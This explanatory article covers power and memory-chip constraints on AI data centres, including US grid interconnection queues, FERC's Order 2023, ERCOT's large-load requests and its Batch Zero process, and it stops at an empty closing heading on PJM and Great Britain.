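# Power grids and memory chips as limits on AI data centres: connection queues, grid investment and the high-bandwidth-memory shortage

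## What does an AI data centre need before it can run?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest sites under construction in 2026 need around a gigawatt of electricity each, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Before it can run, a data centre needs chips and a finished hall with electricity and cooling. The supply chains for both were under strain in 2026. In April, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and publishes forecasts, described a scramble for grid connections and chips. It expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of every leading AI chip, to last through at least the end of 2027.

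### Units and the scale of demand

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity flows. It equals 1,000 megawatts (MW), or a billion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount that flows over a period of time. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares 100 MW with the power that roughly 75,000 homes require, so 1 GW would supply about 750,000 homes. Real sites use somewhat less energy than their rated power suggests, because their load varies and operators install the servers in batches.

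The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, the IEA estimated in April 2026. That was 17% more than the year before, and consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. Averaged over the year, 485 TWh is a draw of about 55 GW. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of it. Total demand rose by 3%, or about 830 TWh, and data centres accounted for a larger share of that growth, about 70 TWh or roughly a twelfth.

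The increase came even though the energy needed for a given AI task had recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, according to the IEA. More people now use AI, and they use it for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video or running an agent through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer.

The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 gives similar figures. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports an estimate of about 1,000 TWh for 2030, double the current level. That implies a current level of around 500 TWh, which fits the April figure. The 2030 estimate is slightly higher than April's projection of 950 TWh. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes the new estimate to the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains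 for the climate publication Carbon Brief that this scenario counts policies governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. Evans also notes that the Outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year's.

The load is difficult to supply because it is added in very large amounts, at particular places, within a year or two. A share of 1.7% would hardly strain the world's power systems if it were spread evenly.

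### From an empty field to a running site

A developer who wants to build a 1 GW data centre first needs land, along with permits to build on it, draw water and run generators. One example is Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research institute, follows such projects through satellite images and permit records. Its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the site's area as more than 450 football pitches, its cost as $32 billion and its electricity demand as similar to that of Seattle's population.

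The need for power limits early on where a data centre can be built. Companies favour states such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and the rules are lighter, because it is easier to supply gigawatts to a single site there. A country's total generating capacity also matters. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW would equal around 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. A single 1 GW site would therefore equal about 3% of British capacity and less than 1% of Japanese capacity.

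The developer then has to secure electricity, which for most sites means connecting to the grid. Transmission lines, the high-voltage lines on tall pylons, carry electricity in bulk from power plants to the regions that use it. Substations are yards of transformers and switches where lines meet and the voltage changes. Grid operators balance supply and demand from second to second and judge whether the network can take on a new user. In some places one utility owns the lines and also operates the system. In Texas, utilities own the lines and a separate body, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), operates the system.

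High voltage makes bulk power transport practical. Power is proportional to voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. On a three-phase line at 345,000 volts, a common level for American transmission, 1 GW requires about 1,700 amperes. At 400 volts, which equipment inside a building might use, the same power would require about 1.4 million amperes, too much for any practical cable. A site of this size therefore connects directly to the transmission network, and the voltage is lowered in stages close to the machines.

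To get that connection, the developer files a request with the utility or grid operator. Engineers then model the network with the new load added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another one fails, and list the upgrades needed. The developer signs an agreement, puts down money, and waits for the utility to build the upgrades. An interconnection queue is the list of projects in this process, from the first study to the end of construction. Power plants applying to supply the grid are in generation queues, and large users such as data centres are in load queues. The totals for the two cannot be added together, because one is proposed supply and the other is proposed demand.

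A firm connection lets the site draw its full power at any time. With a non-firm connection, the operator usually connects the site sooner but may limit its consumption when the network is under strain.

Some developers build their own power plant, usually gas-fired, rather than wait for a grid connection. Engineers call this onsite or "behind-the-meter" generation, since the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Sites that start on their own power almost always get a grid connection as well, according to Epoch AI, and the IEA finds that most data centre operators prefer to be on the grid.

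Whatever its source, the power has to pass through other equipment before a server can use it. IFP lists large transformers, high-capacity switchgear and, in some cases, a new substation. Transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that route the current and cut it off within a fraction of a second if there is a fault. Rows of backup generators, mostly diesel, stand outside the halls in case the main supply fails.

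Batteries are also becoming standard equipment, because AI training causes unusually sharp swings in a site's power demand. Thousands of chips that train a model together all compute at once, then all pause to exchange results. The IEA reports that the site's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The site needs batteries to absorb these swings before they reach the grid or a gas turbine.

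All the electricity that enters the servers leaves them as heat, so cooling takes up much of the remaining equipment. Fans are enough to cool older servers. In the newest ones, liquid runs through plates on top of the chips and carries the heat to cooling units outside, where large fans blow it off. Epoch AI uses these units to identify AI data centres in satellite images because they are large and regular in shape. Cooling and electrical losses raise the total power draw of an efficient modern site to 1.1 to 1.2 times that of its computers alone. At the upper figure, a 1 GW site has about 830 MW left for computing.

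Technicians install the servers last, in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 AI chips and draws around 130 kilowatts. At that rate, 830 MW would power some 6,400 racks, or roughly 460,000 chips. Newer racks have a higher power density, and according to the IEA, the peak demand of a single rack could equal that of 65 households by 2027.

A data centre can start running before the whole site is finished. In April 2026 the Abilene campus had 0.3 GW in operation, and six more Stargate sites in the United States were under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Operators fill the halls gradually and often ask at the start for a larger grid connection than they need. A site's announced size, contracted grid capacity and actual load can therefore be quite different, which makes it much harder to forecast demand from a list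 of projects.

### What an AI chip consists of

What trade reports call an AI chip has three parts. The first is the processor, which is designed by companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google and usually made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very fast. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC does most of this too, with a method it calls CoWoS.

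A usable AI chip requires a processor, memory, and packaging to join them. The scarcest of the three limits how many AI chips can be made in a given year.

### Which shortage counts

The same reasoning applies to chips and power together. Suppose that in some year chipmakers deliver enough chips to fill 10 GW of data centres, but only 8 GW of new data-centre capacity has electricity. The world then gains 8 GW of AI computing, and the chips for the other 2 GW go unused. Another gigawatt of power would raise the total to 9 GW, while more chips would add nothing. Power is the binding constraint in this case, meaning the only input of which a little more would raise total AI computing.

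New computing capacity equals min(*C*, *P*), where *C* is the capacity that the available chips could fill and *P* is the capacity that has power. *C* and *P* are themselves minimums. If there were processors for 14 GW, packaging for 12 GW and memory for 10 GW, *C* would be 10 GW, limited by memory. *P* is likewise limited by whichever of the building, the grid connection, the transformers and the power generation supports the least capacity.

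The binding constraint can also change quickly. In the example, power is the limit only until *P* reaches 10 GW. After that, chips are the limit, and more substations don't help. The industry can therefore be short of power and short of memory within the same year, and two companies can face different shortages at the same time. One may have chips on order but no powered site for them, while its competitor has a powered hall but no chips to put in it.

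Gigawatts measure the electricity that chips draw, not how much computing they do. If a new generation of chips does twice as much computing per watt, 8 GW provides twice as much computing as before without new power lines. Scarce power therefore makes efficient chips more valuable and gives owners a reason to replace older chips early.

### Why the building is ready before the grid

How long power stays scarce depends on how fast data centres and the grid can each add capacity. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the time to build a data centre at 1 to 3 years, and the time to plan, permit and complete new grid infrastructure at 5 to 15 years.

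Evidence from individual sites agrees with the shorter figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Across all the gigawatt-scale projects Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

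Suppose a developer starts building a data centre on 1 January 2027, and a utility starts work the same day on the new power line that will serve it. On the IEA's ranges, the data centre would be ready between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, and the line between 2032 and 2042. The data centre would therefore wait between two and fourteen years for the line.

Not every site needs a new line. Engineers build grids for the hours of highest demand, and according to the IEA, much of the network often has unused capacity the rest of the time. A developer who finds a strong substation with spare capacity may need little more than a short link and a few transformers. But such sites are limited, and other developers and power plant builders are looking for them too. Power plant builders face the same mismatch, since a wind or solar project takes 1 to 5 years to build and also needs a grid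 that can take its output.

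## How many power plants are waiting to connect, and why does it take years?

At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of proposed power plants and batteries in the US were waiting to connect to the transmission grid. The American Public Power Association reported this figure in July 2026 from the latest annual survey by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The previous edition, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), put the capacity of all US plants then operating at about 1,320 GW. If the past is a guide, developers will build only a small part of the capacity now waiting, and each completed plant will start operating about five years after its developer applied.

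Data centres wait in separate load queues, but the generation queue affects them too, because a grid needs enough power plants as well as enough wires.

### From application to operation

The developer of a 200 MW solar farm, for example, starts by sending an interconnection request to the grid operator, or to the local utility in regions without one. The request gives the plant's size and where it would join the network. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets the rules for most of the American transmission grid, also requires a deposit towards the cost of the studies, based on the plant's size, and proof that the developer has rights to at least 90% of the site.

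Engineers then carry out an impact study, much as they would for a new data centre. If the plant would overload part of the network, they work out which "network upgrades" would prevent this and what those would cost.

In most regions the developer pays for these upgrades, and the bill can decide whether the project goes ahead. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven grid operators for the industry group Advanced Energy United, mentions a dispute over these costs. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, allocated the cost of a $71.6 million upgrade in a study that included the developer RWE Clean Energy. RWE complained to FERC, which rejected the complaint in March 2026 but encouraged PJM to look for ways to make costs less uncertain.

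A facilities study then produces a detailed design and a firmer price for the equipment. Next, the developer signs an interconnection agreement with the grid operator or utility. This contract sets the operating terms and who pays for what. After that, the utility builds the upgrades and the developer builds the plant, which also requires permits, finance and usually a buyer for the electricity.

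Rand and colleagues found that the median time for this last stage, from agreement to operation, rose from 11 months for plants completed in 2007 to 19 months in 2015 and 35 months in 2024. Faster studies can't shorten this stage. Campbell and colleagues blame the delays on scarce electrical equipment, slow construction of upgrades, local permits, and developers who delay because they have no customer yet.

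The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is outside FERC's jurisdiction and uses a different system, known as "connect and manage". It lets a plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, and orders plants to reduce their output when lines are full. ERCOT requests made since 2010 took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 or 36 months elsewhere. In return, owners accept that they will sometimes be unable to sell all the power their plants could produce.

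### Why one withdrawal delayed the projects behind it

Grid operators traditionally studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Each study assumed that everyone ahead in the queue would build, so a withdrawal could make the results of later studies wrong.

Suppose a line has room for 300 MW, and developers A, B and C apply in that order, each with a 200 MW plant. A fits, which leaves 100 MW. B does not fit, so the study assigns B the cost of a $60 million upgrade that adds 300 MW of room. After B connects, 200 MW is left, so C fits and pays nothing.

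If B now withdraws, nobody builds the upgrade. C needs 200 MW but the line has only 100 MW to spare, so the engineers must study C again. Under the new study, C must pay the $60 million for the upgrade. If C can't afford it and withdraws too, the engineers have to redo the study for the next developer in line.

If A had withdrawn, B would have fitted without an upgrade, and C would have had to pay for one instead.

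According to FERC, the one-by-one method worked well when grid operators handled a small number of mostly large plants each year. By the end of 2022 there were more than 10,000 active requests, and 68% of the 2,179 studies that grid operators and utilities completed that year were late. Developers also had a reason to apply early and often because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, they cannot know the cost of connecting at a particular place before entering the queue. Many leave once they see the price, which leads to more restudies.

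### Group studies and readiness tests

FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, requires the operators and utilities under its jurisdiction to study requests in groups, or clusters. Several had already switched to this method. The standard timetable allows 150 days for the cluster study. Projects in a cluster share the cost of upgrades according to how much each contributes to the need for them.

In a cluster, the engineers would study A, B and C together. They need 600 MW in total on a line with room for 300 MW, so all three require the same $60 million upgrade. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million. If B then withdraws, the remaining 400 MW still needs the upgrade, and A and C pay $30 million each. The engineers redo one group study instead of a series of individual ones, but a withdrawal still raises costs for the developers who stay.

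The order is therefore also meant to keep weak projects out. A developer must control the whole site by the time it signs up for the facilities study. It pays a further "commercial readiness" deposit at the start of each study, and in the later stages this deposit is a rising percentage of the project's upgrade costs. A developer that withdraws owes a penalty if this materially affects the cost or timing of other projects. FERC also introduced penalties for grid operators and utilities that miss study deadlines, which they previously only had to make "reasonable efforts" to meet.

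Studying projects in clusters does not by itself prevent a backlog. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already did this, yet by mid-2024 it was redoing studies for every cluster from 2018 to 2023. The results for new projects depended on so many unsettled older projects that SPP postponed the next round. It has since cleared much of the backlog, partly by using software that cut the time to build a network model from 12 weeks to two.

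SPP is now going further than the order requires. From 2027 it will plan upgrades in advance and charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt to connect at chosen locations. It expects to sign agreements 180 days after applications close, compared with at least a year under its existing process. Campbell and colleagues consider this the most promising reform in any region, but as of June 2026 SPP had not announced the fee, and a high fee could put developers off.

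### The size of the queue

The national queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The table shows the Berkeley laboratory's figures for 2023, as reported by Utility Dive, and for 2024 and 2025.

| Capacity in the queue (GW) | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | over 1,000 | 956 | 773 |
| Storage, nearly all batteries | over 1,000 | 890 | 749 |
| Wind | 360 | 271 | 220 |
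| Natural gas | 79 | 136 | 253 |
| Total, with other types | about 2,600 | 2,290 | 2,061 |

Solar and storage still made up almost three quarters of the queue at the end of 2025. Gas had more than tripled in two years while every other large category shrank.

More recent counts are lower, though they differ in coverage. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from the company that compiles data for the Berkeley survey, gives 1,919 GW for the end of June 2026. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW for the same month, covering the seven regional grid operators and the major utilities elsewhere. Because both counts are for June, the gap between them does not show a further fall.

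All these totals add up the maximum output of very different power sources. A solar farm produces nothing at night, and a battery has to charge from other plants before it can supply anything, so a gigawatt of either does less to keep a data centre running around the clock than a gigawatt of gas.

The IEA estimated in *Electricity 2026* that over 2,500 GW of projects worldwide were stalled in grid queues. That total includes renewable plants, storage and large loads, so it mixes proposed supply with proposed demand. The American generation queue alone is more than four fifths as large, which suggests that the IEA used a narrower definition of a waiting project.

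### How long projects wait and how many succeed

The median time from request to operation rose from 22 months for plants completed in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. More than half of the plants in the 2024 sample were in Texas, where connections are quicker, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer. In the newest edition, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the whole process took more than five years.

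Interconnection.fyi found that plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Order 2023 can explain little of that drop, since a plant that waited 4.8 years joined the queue in about 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. In June 2026, Campbell and colleagues saw no strong evidence yet that connections had become faster.

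How long projects wait before withdrawing is a better early test of the reforms. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025 and 40 months in 2024. Developers seem to be giving up on weak projects sooner, as FERC intended.

Most projects withdraw from the queue. Rand and colleagues found that, of the capacity developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024 and 77% had been withdrawn, with most of the rest still active. In the newest edition, which adds requests from 2020 and runs to the end of 2025, the share operating is again 13% and the share withdrawn is 75%.

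Completion rates vary by technology and region. Of the gas capacity that requested connection between 2000 and 2019, 17% was operating by the end of 2024, compared with 15% of wind, 9% of solar and 5% of stand-alone batteries. Many of the battery requests were recent, so those projects had had less time to finish. Texas completed 22% of its requested capacity and New York 8%.

Developers also withdraw projects after signing a connection agreement. By the end of 2024, they had withdrawn 43% of the capacity covered by agreements signed between 2000 and 2021. At the end of 2025, 536 GW in the queue had a signed or draft agreement. This is the most advanced part of the queue, but if past experience is a guide, developers will still abandon a large share of it.

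If 13% of the 2,061 GW in the queue is completed, about 270 GW of plants will be built. The actual figure could be higher, because the projects still in line have outlasted many others and the newer ones had to meet stricter requirements to enter the queue.

### Why a shorter queue does not mean more power plants

Projects leave the queue when they start operating or when developers withdraw them, and in recent years far more capacity has been withdrawn than has started operating. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests during 2025, about 14 times the 53 GW of new capacity they added to the grid that year. The 53 GW figure comes from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), published by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

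In *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, Wilson (2026) reports for S&P Global that over 1,800 GW of projects that entered American queues in 2020 or later had withdrawn by August 2026. Hybrid projects, mostly solar farms with batteries, made up over 550 GW of that, stand-alone batteries just over 460 GW and solar alone 419 GW.

Some of these projects would never have gone ahead, and their withdrawal frees engineers to study better ones. Others may have been viable. In July 2025, Congress brought forward the end of tax credits for renewable energy, and withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of that year. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes the timing partly to the tax changes and partly to large clusters in SPP and the Midwest that reached points where developers had to commit or leave.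 Campbell and colleagues add that uncertainty about costs may drive out sound projects whose owners are less willing to take risks.

PJM's queue had the largest swing. By Wilson's count, its active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog, and in May 2026 it removed 353 old requests because their developers had to apply again under the new rules. Then 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for the first cycle of the reformed process, so the queue had grown again by August. The number of power plants hardly changed between June and August, so the length of the queue is a poor measure of PJM's progress.

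Even so, developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a record. Solar accounts for 51% of that, batteries for 28% and wind for 14%. Natural gas makes up only 7%, or about 6 GW, as Carolina Country reported from the same government data.

### The return of gas and the fast tracks

So far, most of the growth in gas power is in proposed plants still waiting to connect. S&P Global found that proposed gas capacity rose by nearly 68% in the year to June 2026, after a 159% increase the year before, and names demand from data centres as a main cause. Gas now makes up 46% of the queue in the Southeast, and about half of the capacity in PJM's new cycle, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Half of PJM's 200 GW Queue Is NatGas* (2026).

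Three grid operators have let selected plants skip the normal queue because they fear running short of power. PJM's Reliability Resource Initiative was a single round for projects that could deliver dependable capacity soon. MISO, the Midwest operator, runs quarterly studies until mid-2027 for projects that state regulators certify as necessary, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. SPP held one round in autumn 2025, and only utilities and others responsible for securing supply could nominate projects. It took in 36 projects totalling 13.3 GW, 72% of it from thermal plants, which make electricity from heat. Gas accounts for roughly 69% of the fast-tracked capacity in PJM and 75% in MISO, according to the energy data company Enverus (2026).

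Other developers object that these projects take the remaining grid capacity from those who applied earlier. In MISO, the fast-track and ordinary studies run in parallel and can allocate the same transmission capacity to projects in both. SPP replied that its round was a one-time measure until a better process was in place. FERC accepted that argument, but a court was still reviewing the programme in June 2026.

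A faster study also doesn't help a developer who can't get a turbine. A backlog in turbine orders led Advanced Power Services to seek changes to a project in PJM's fast track (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). PJM objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers, and FERC refused it in July (Howland, 2026, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*).

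### How the backlog reaches a data centre

A grid operator needs enough dependable generation to cover the hour of highest demand, plus a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Suppose a region's peak demand is 100 GW, its reserve requirement is 15%, and it has exactly 115 GW of dependable capacity. A data centre that adds 1 GW to the peak raises the requirement to 116.15 GW. This leaves the region 1.15 GW short, even if the line to the site has spare capacity. If the data centre takes two years to build and a new power plant takes five, the shortage lasts three years, or longer if old plants close in the meantime.

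SPP concluded in 2025 that its region was not adding generation fast enough to keep up with demand, including from data centres. Campbell and colleagues found that PJM's four-year overhaul of its queue had contributed to a supply shortfall there. A developer with an idea for a power plant in PJM in 2023 had to wait until 2026 for PJM to begin reviewing it. A data centre that started construction in 2023 could have been finished by then.

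Enverus expects the fast tracks to improve reserves considerably in PJM, MISO and SPP by 2030, but warns of too much supply if demand grows less than forecast. That risk helps explain why developers hesitate even after they have permission to connect. According to *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), over 55 GW of generation had cleared PJM's queue by June 2026. Thomas, who heads an association of power producers in the region, argues that these projects now need contracts with data centres and more transmission lines. The producers would benefit from such contracts, but the argument is plausible, since few lenders will finance a plant without an assured buyer. Some developers are therefore waiting for commitments from data centres that are still waiting for power themselves.

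The same engineers also study requests to connect both power plants and large electricity users. Campbell and colleagues warn that the many applications from large users in Texas could slow ERCOT's studies of power plants. PJM has proposed overhauling its queues for both electricity users and power plants. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers on 1 December, Miller (2026) argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow connections for power plants and customers.

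## How much data-centre demand is waiting to connect, and how much of it is real?

As of June 2026, large electricity users had asked to connect about 474 GW of demand to the Texas grid, and data centres accounted for roughly 90% of it. Pablo Vegas, chief executive of the grid operator, ERCOT, gave the figure to a state senate committee in July (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). The grid's record demand was 85.5 GW, in August 2023. The large users that ERCOT had already allowed to connect were drawing only about 4 GW.

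ERCOT counts any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more as a large load. The category includes data centres, cryptocurrency mines and big industrial plants. The table shows how quickly the requests grew. The first two totals come from Latitude Media, the third from Vegas in April, and the fourth from a June explainer by ERCOT (2026).

| Date of the count | Large-load requests (GW) | Multiple of the record peak |
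|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 | 0.7 |
| November 2025 | 226 | 2.6 |
| 26 March 2026 | 410 | 4.8 |
| Published 18 June 2026 | over 438 | 5.1 |
| June 2026, reported 29 July | 474 | 5.5 |

Part of this growth came in sudden jumps. In March 2026, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reported 137 new requests that staff had not yet added to the total. They totalled about 140 GW by 2036, an average of just over 1 GW each. That is more than twice the size of the whole queue a year and a half earlier.

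### Requested, approved and running load

Most of the requests are at a very early stage. In its report for April 2026, ERCOT divided a total of 445.8 GW by status. No one had submitted engineering studies for 321 GW, or 72% of the total. ERCOT was reviewing studies for another 93.7 GW, and 22 GW had met the planning requirements. A further 3.2 GW had permission to switch on but was not yet operating, and 5.9 GW was in operation.

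Other published figures for running load range from about 3.9 GW to 7.5 GW. The higher figure probably counts approved load rather than load in use. In autumn 2025, ERCOT had given 7,502 MW of large loads "approval to energize", which allows a site to start taking power, but only 4,126 MW of that was in use. By June 2026, the approved total had risen to 8,926 MW, while the load in use had fallen to 3,966 MW, according to ERCOT's monthly overview.

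ERCOT calculates the lower figure by adding together each site's highest consumption during the month. Because sites can peak at different times, this sum can exceed the most power they drew at any one moment. In practice the difference is small. For March 2026, the sum of separate peaks was 3,883 MW and the highest simultaneous load was 3,801 MW.

The 5.9 GW in the April report is larger because it counts each site's highest recorded consumption, in whichever month that occurred. Some sites must therefore have drawn considerably more in the past than they do now. All these counts include cryptocurrency mines, so they all overstate the load from AI data centres in Texas.

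The monthly figure is the best guide to what the grid supplies now. On that measure, sites were using 44% of the approved capacity in June 2026, down from 55% in the autumn.

### Why developers ask for more than they build

Companies used to be able to join the Texas queue just by filling in an information form, The Texas Tribune reported in June 2026. Matthew Boms, who heads an association of energy companies in the state, told the newspaper that speculators were entering the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build a data centre. A speculator can hope to sell land at a higher price if it comes with a place in the queue.

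Serious companies inflate the total too. A firm that wants one 500 MW campus can't know which utility can supply it soonest. If it applies at four sites and builds at whichever can connect it first, its requests add up to 2 GW for a 500 MW project. According to Latitude Media, industry experts suspect that the largest technology companies do this, but large users did not have to disclose overlapping requests as power plant developers do.

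Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, directs the state's Public Utility Commission to make large electricity users disclose whether they have similar connection requests under review elsewhere in Texas. The requirement does not cover requests in other states, so a company that has also applied in Ohio or Virginia could still appear in several queues.

Deposits have been low compared with the value of a connection. In March 2026 the commission proposed a security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site, and the same rate applies in ERCOT's new study process. That would deter a land speculator with little capital, but it is less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's $32 billion figure for the cost of the Abilene campus. A company with that budget could afford to hold several places in the queue, especially if it expects a partial refund. Under the proposal, 20% of the security would be refundable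 at the intermediate stage, before the final agreement turns the security into a non-refundable fee.

Some requests are for real projects but overstate how much power they will use. An operator that might expand has reason to request the full amount at once, because a second request would go to the back of the queue. A campus with a 1 GW connection might use 200 MW in its first year, while its halls are still filling up. It may never reach the full gigawatt, because designers leave a margin for the hottest days and for all the machines working at once.

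Nobody knows how much of the queue each of these habits explains. Boms said that ERCOT itself does not know exactly how many requests won't lead to completed projects.

### How Batch Zero sorts the queue

ERCOT designed its old procedure for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. Engineers studied each project separately, and every new one could invalidate the results for others in the area, as withdrawals did in power-plant queues. An approved project had no reserved capacity until it switched on, so ERCOT could restudy it repeatedly.

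The replacement is a group study called Batch Zero, which the Public Utility Commission approved on 18 June 2026. ERCOT will model all eligible projects together and decide how many megawatts each can have in every year from 2028 to 2032. It says it is the first American grid operator to study large users in batches.

To take part, a project of at least 75 MW needed an existing engineering study that met ERCOT's criteria. Most developers also had to supply a dynamic model, a computer simulation of how the site's equipment responds when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. The model matters because many data centres disconnect themselves during a disturbance to protect their servers. In June 2026 ERCOT reported that four groups of large loads could drop more than 3.2 GW in this way, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Losing that much demand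 at once can destabilise the grid, as losing several power plants can.

ERCOT puts projects into three classes:

- **Base load** covers the projects furthest along. They keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them.
- **Studied load** has no guaranteed amount. After the group study, a project may receive all the capacity it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.
- **Excluded load** must wait for a future study. ERCOT expects to open the next one, Batch 1, in summer 2027.

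The tests for base load are meant to show that a project will be built. Depending on how the project qualifies, its developer may have to confirm that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed contracts with builders and found a customer for the site. The developer must also prove that it controls the land. For many of the other requirements, developers at first provide only a signed declaration, and ERCOT checks the documents later.

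The deadline for studies and dynamic models was 10 July. On 19 August, Vegas showed state legislators the projects' status as of 28 July.

| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

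These add up to about 498 GW. Batch Zero removed nearly three fifths of that, leaving roughly 205 GW eligible, which was still 2.4 times the record peak. The base load alone equalled three quarters of that peak.

Projects in the less advanced classes are also much larger. The average project is about 430 MW for base load and 900 MW for studied load. This may be because AI companies have moved to bigger campuses, making newer requests larger, or because developers who have not yet paid for equipment have less reason to keep their requests modest. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

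An independent estimate of the serious projects had been far lower. In June, Enverus expected only 55 projects, totalling 21.7 GW, to enter Batch Zero and another 37 GW to wait for later batches (Haubert (2026), in *ERCOT Large Load*). Enverus started from a list of 197 projects, whereas ERCOT classified 688. Enverus also treated Batch Zero as a strict test of readiness, while ERCOT's July figures reflect only whether the studies and models existed. Many of the projects in those figures could still fail when ERCOT examines their contracts and finances.

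CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, said in July that 14 GW of large loads in its territory was likely to be eligible for Texas's "Batch Zero" interconnection process (Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new demand through 2030, mostly for data centres and cryptocurrency mines. That is almost half the Texas grid's record peak demand. AEP cautions that the timing depends on whether the resources to supply these customers are available.

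### The August audit

ERCOT was due to tell developers their classes by 7 August. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a full audit of data centres in the connection process. Projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026).

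ERCOT postponed the classification and stopped approving new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. In a presentation of 20 August, ERCOT said that the pause would affect 17 sites through the end of 2026. These sites lacked only permission to switch on, and their combined peak demand will reach 6,608 MW over five years. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is so much larger than the 17 sites' demand that it must also include projects years from operation, for which a few months' delay matters less.

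The review also showed that many applicants were unprepared. ERCOT had examined 290 dynamic models by 20 August and found only about 18% acceptable at first review. Developers with a deficient model get 24 days to correct it. ERCOT also received 41 requests to excuse a missed requirement and declined to take up 21 of them because the projects had no qualifying study.

ERCOT sent utilities provisional classes on 3 September. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) gives no totals in gigawatts, and it attaches conditions to many of the results, such as passing the audit, correcting the project's model or obtaining an exception from the commission. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) told its clients that developers moved from base load to studied load had three business days to object.

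The audit results are due on 10 December 2026, a week before the commission meets to consider them. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail the audit or do not respond. It plans to deliver the study by 9 April 2027, although in August it could not yet say whether the audit would delay this. Developers will then have until about June 2027 to put up money and prove that they control their sites. After that, ERCOT will repeat the study with only the committed projects and publish a transmission plan in autumn 2027.

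The commitment deadline will probably show more clearly than any step so far how much of the queue is real. By then each developer will know how much power it can have, when, and at what price, and those that applied in several places will have to choose among them.

### PJM and Great Britain

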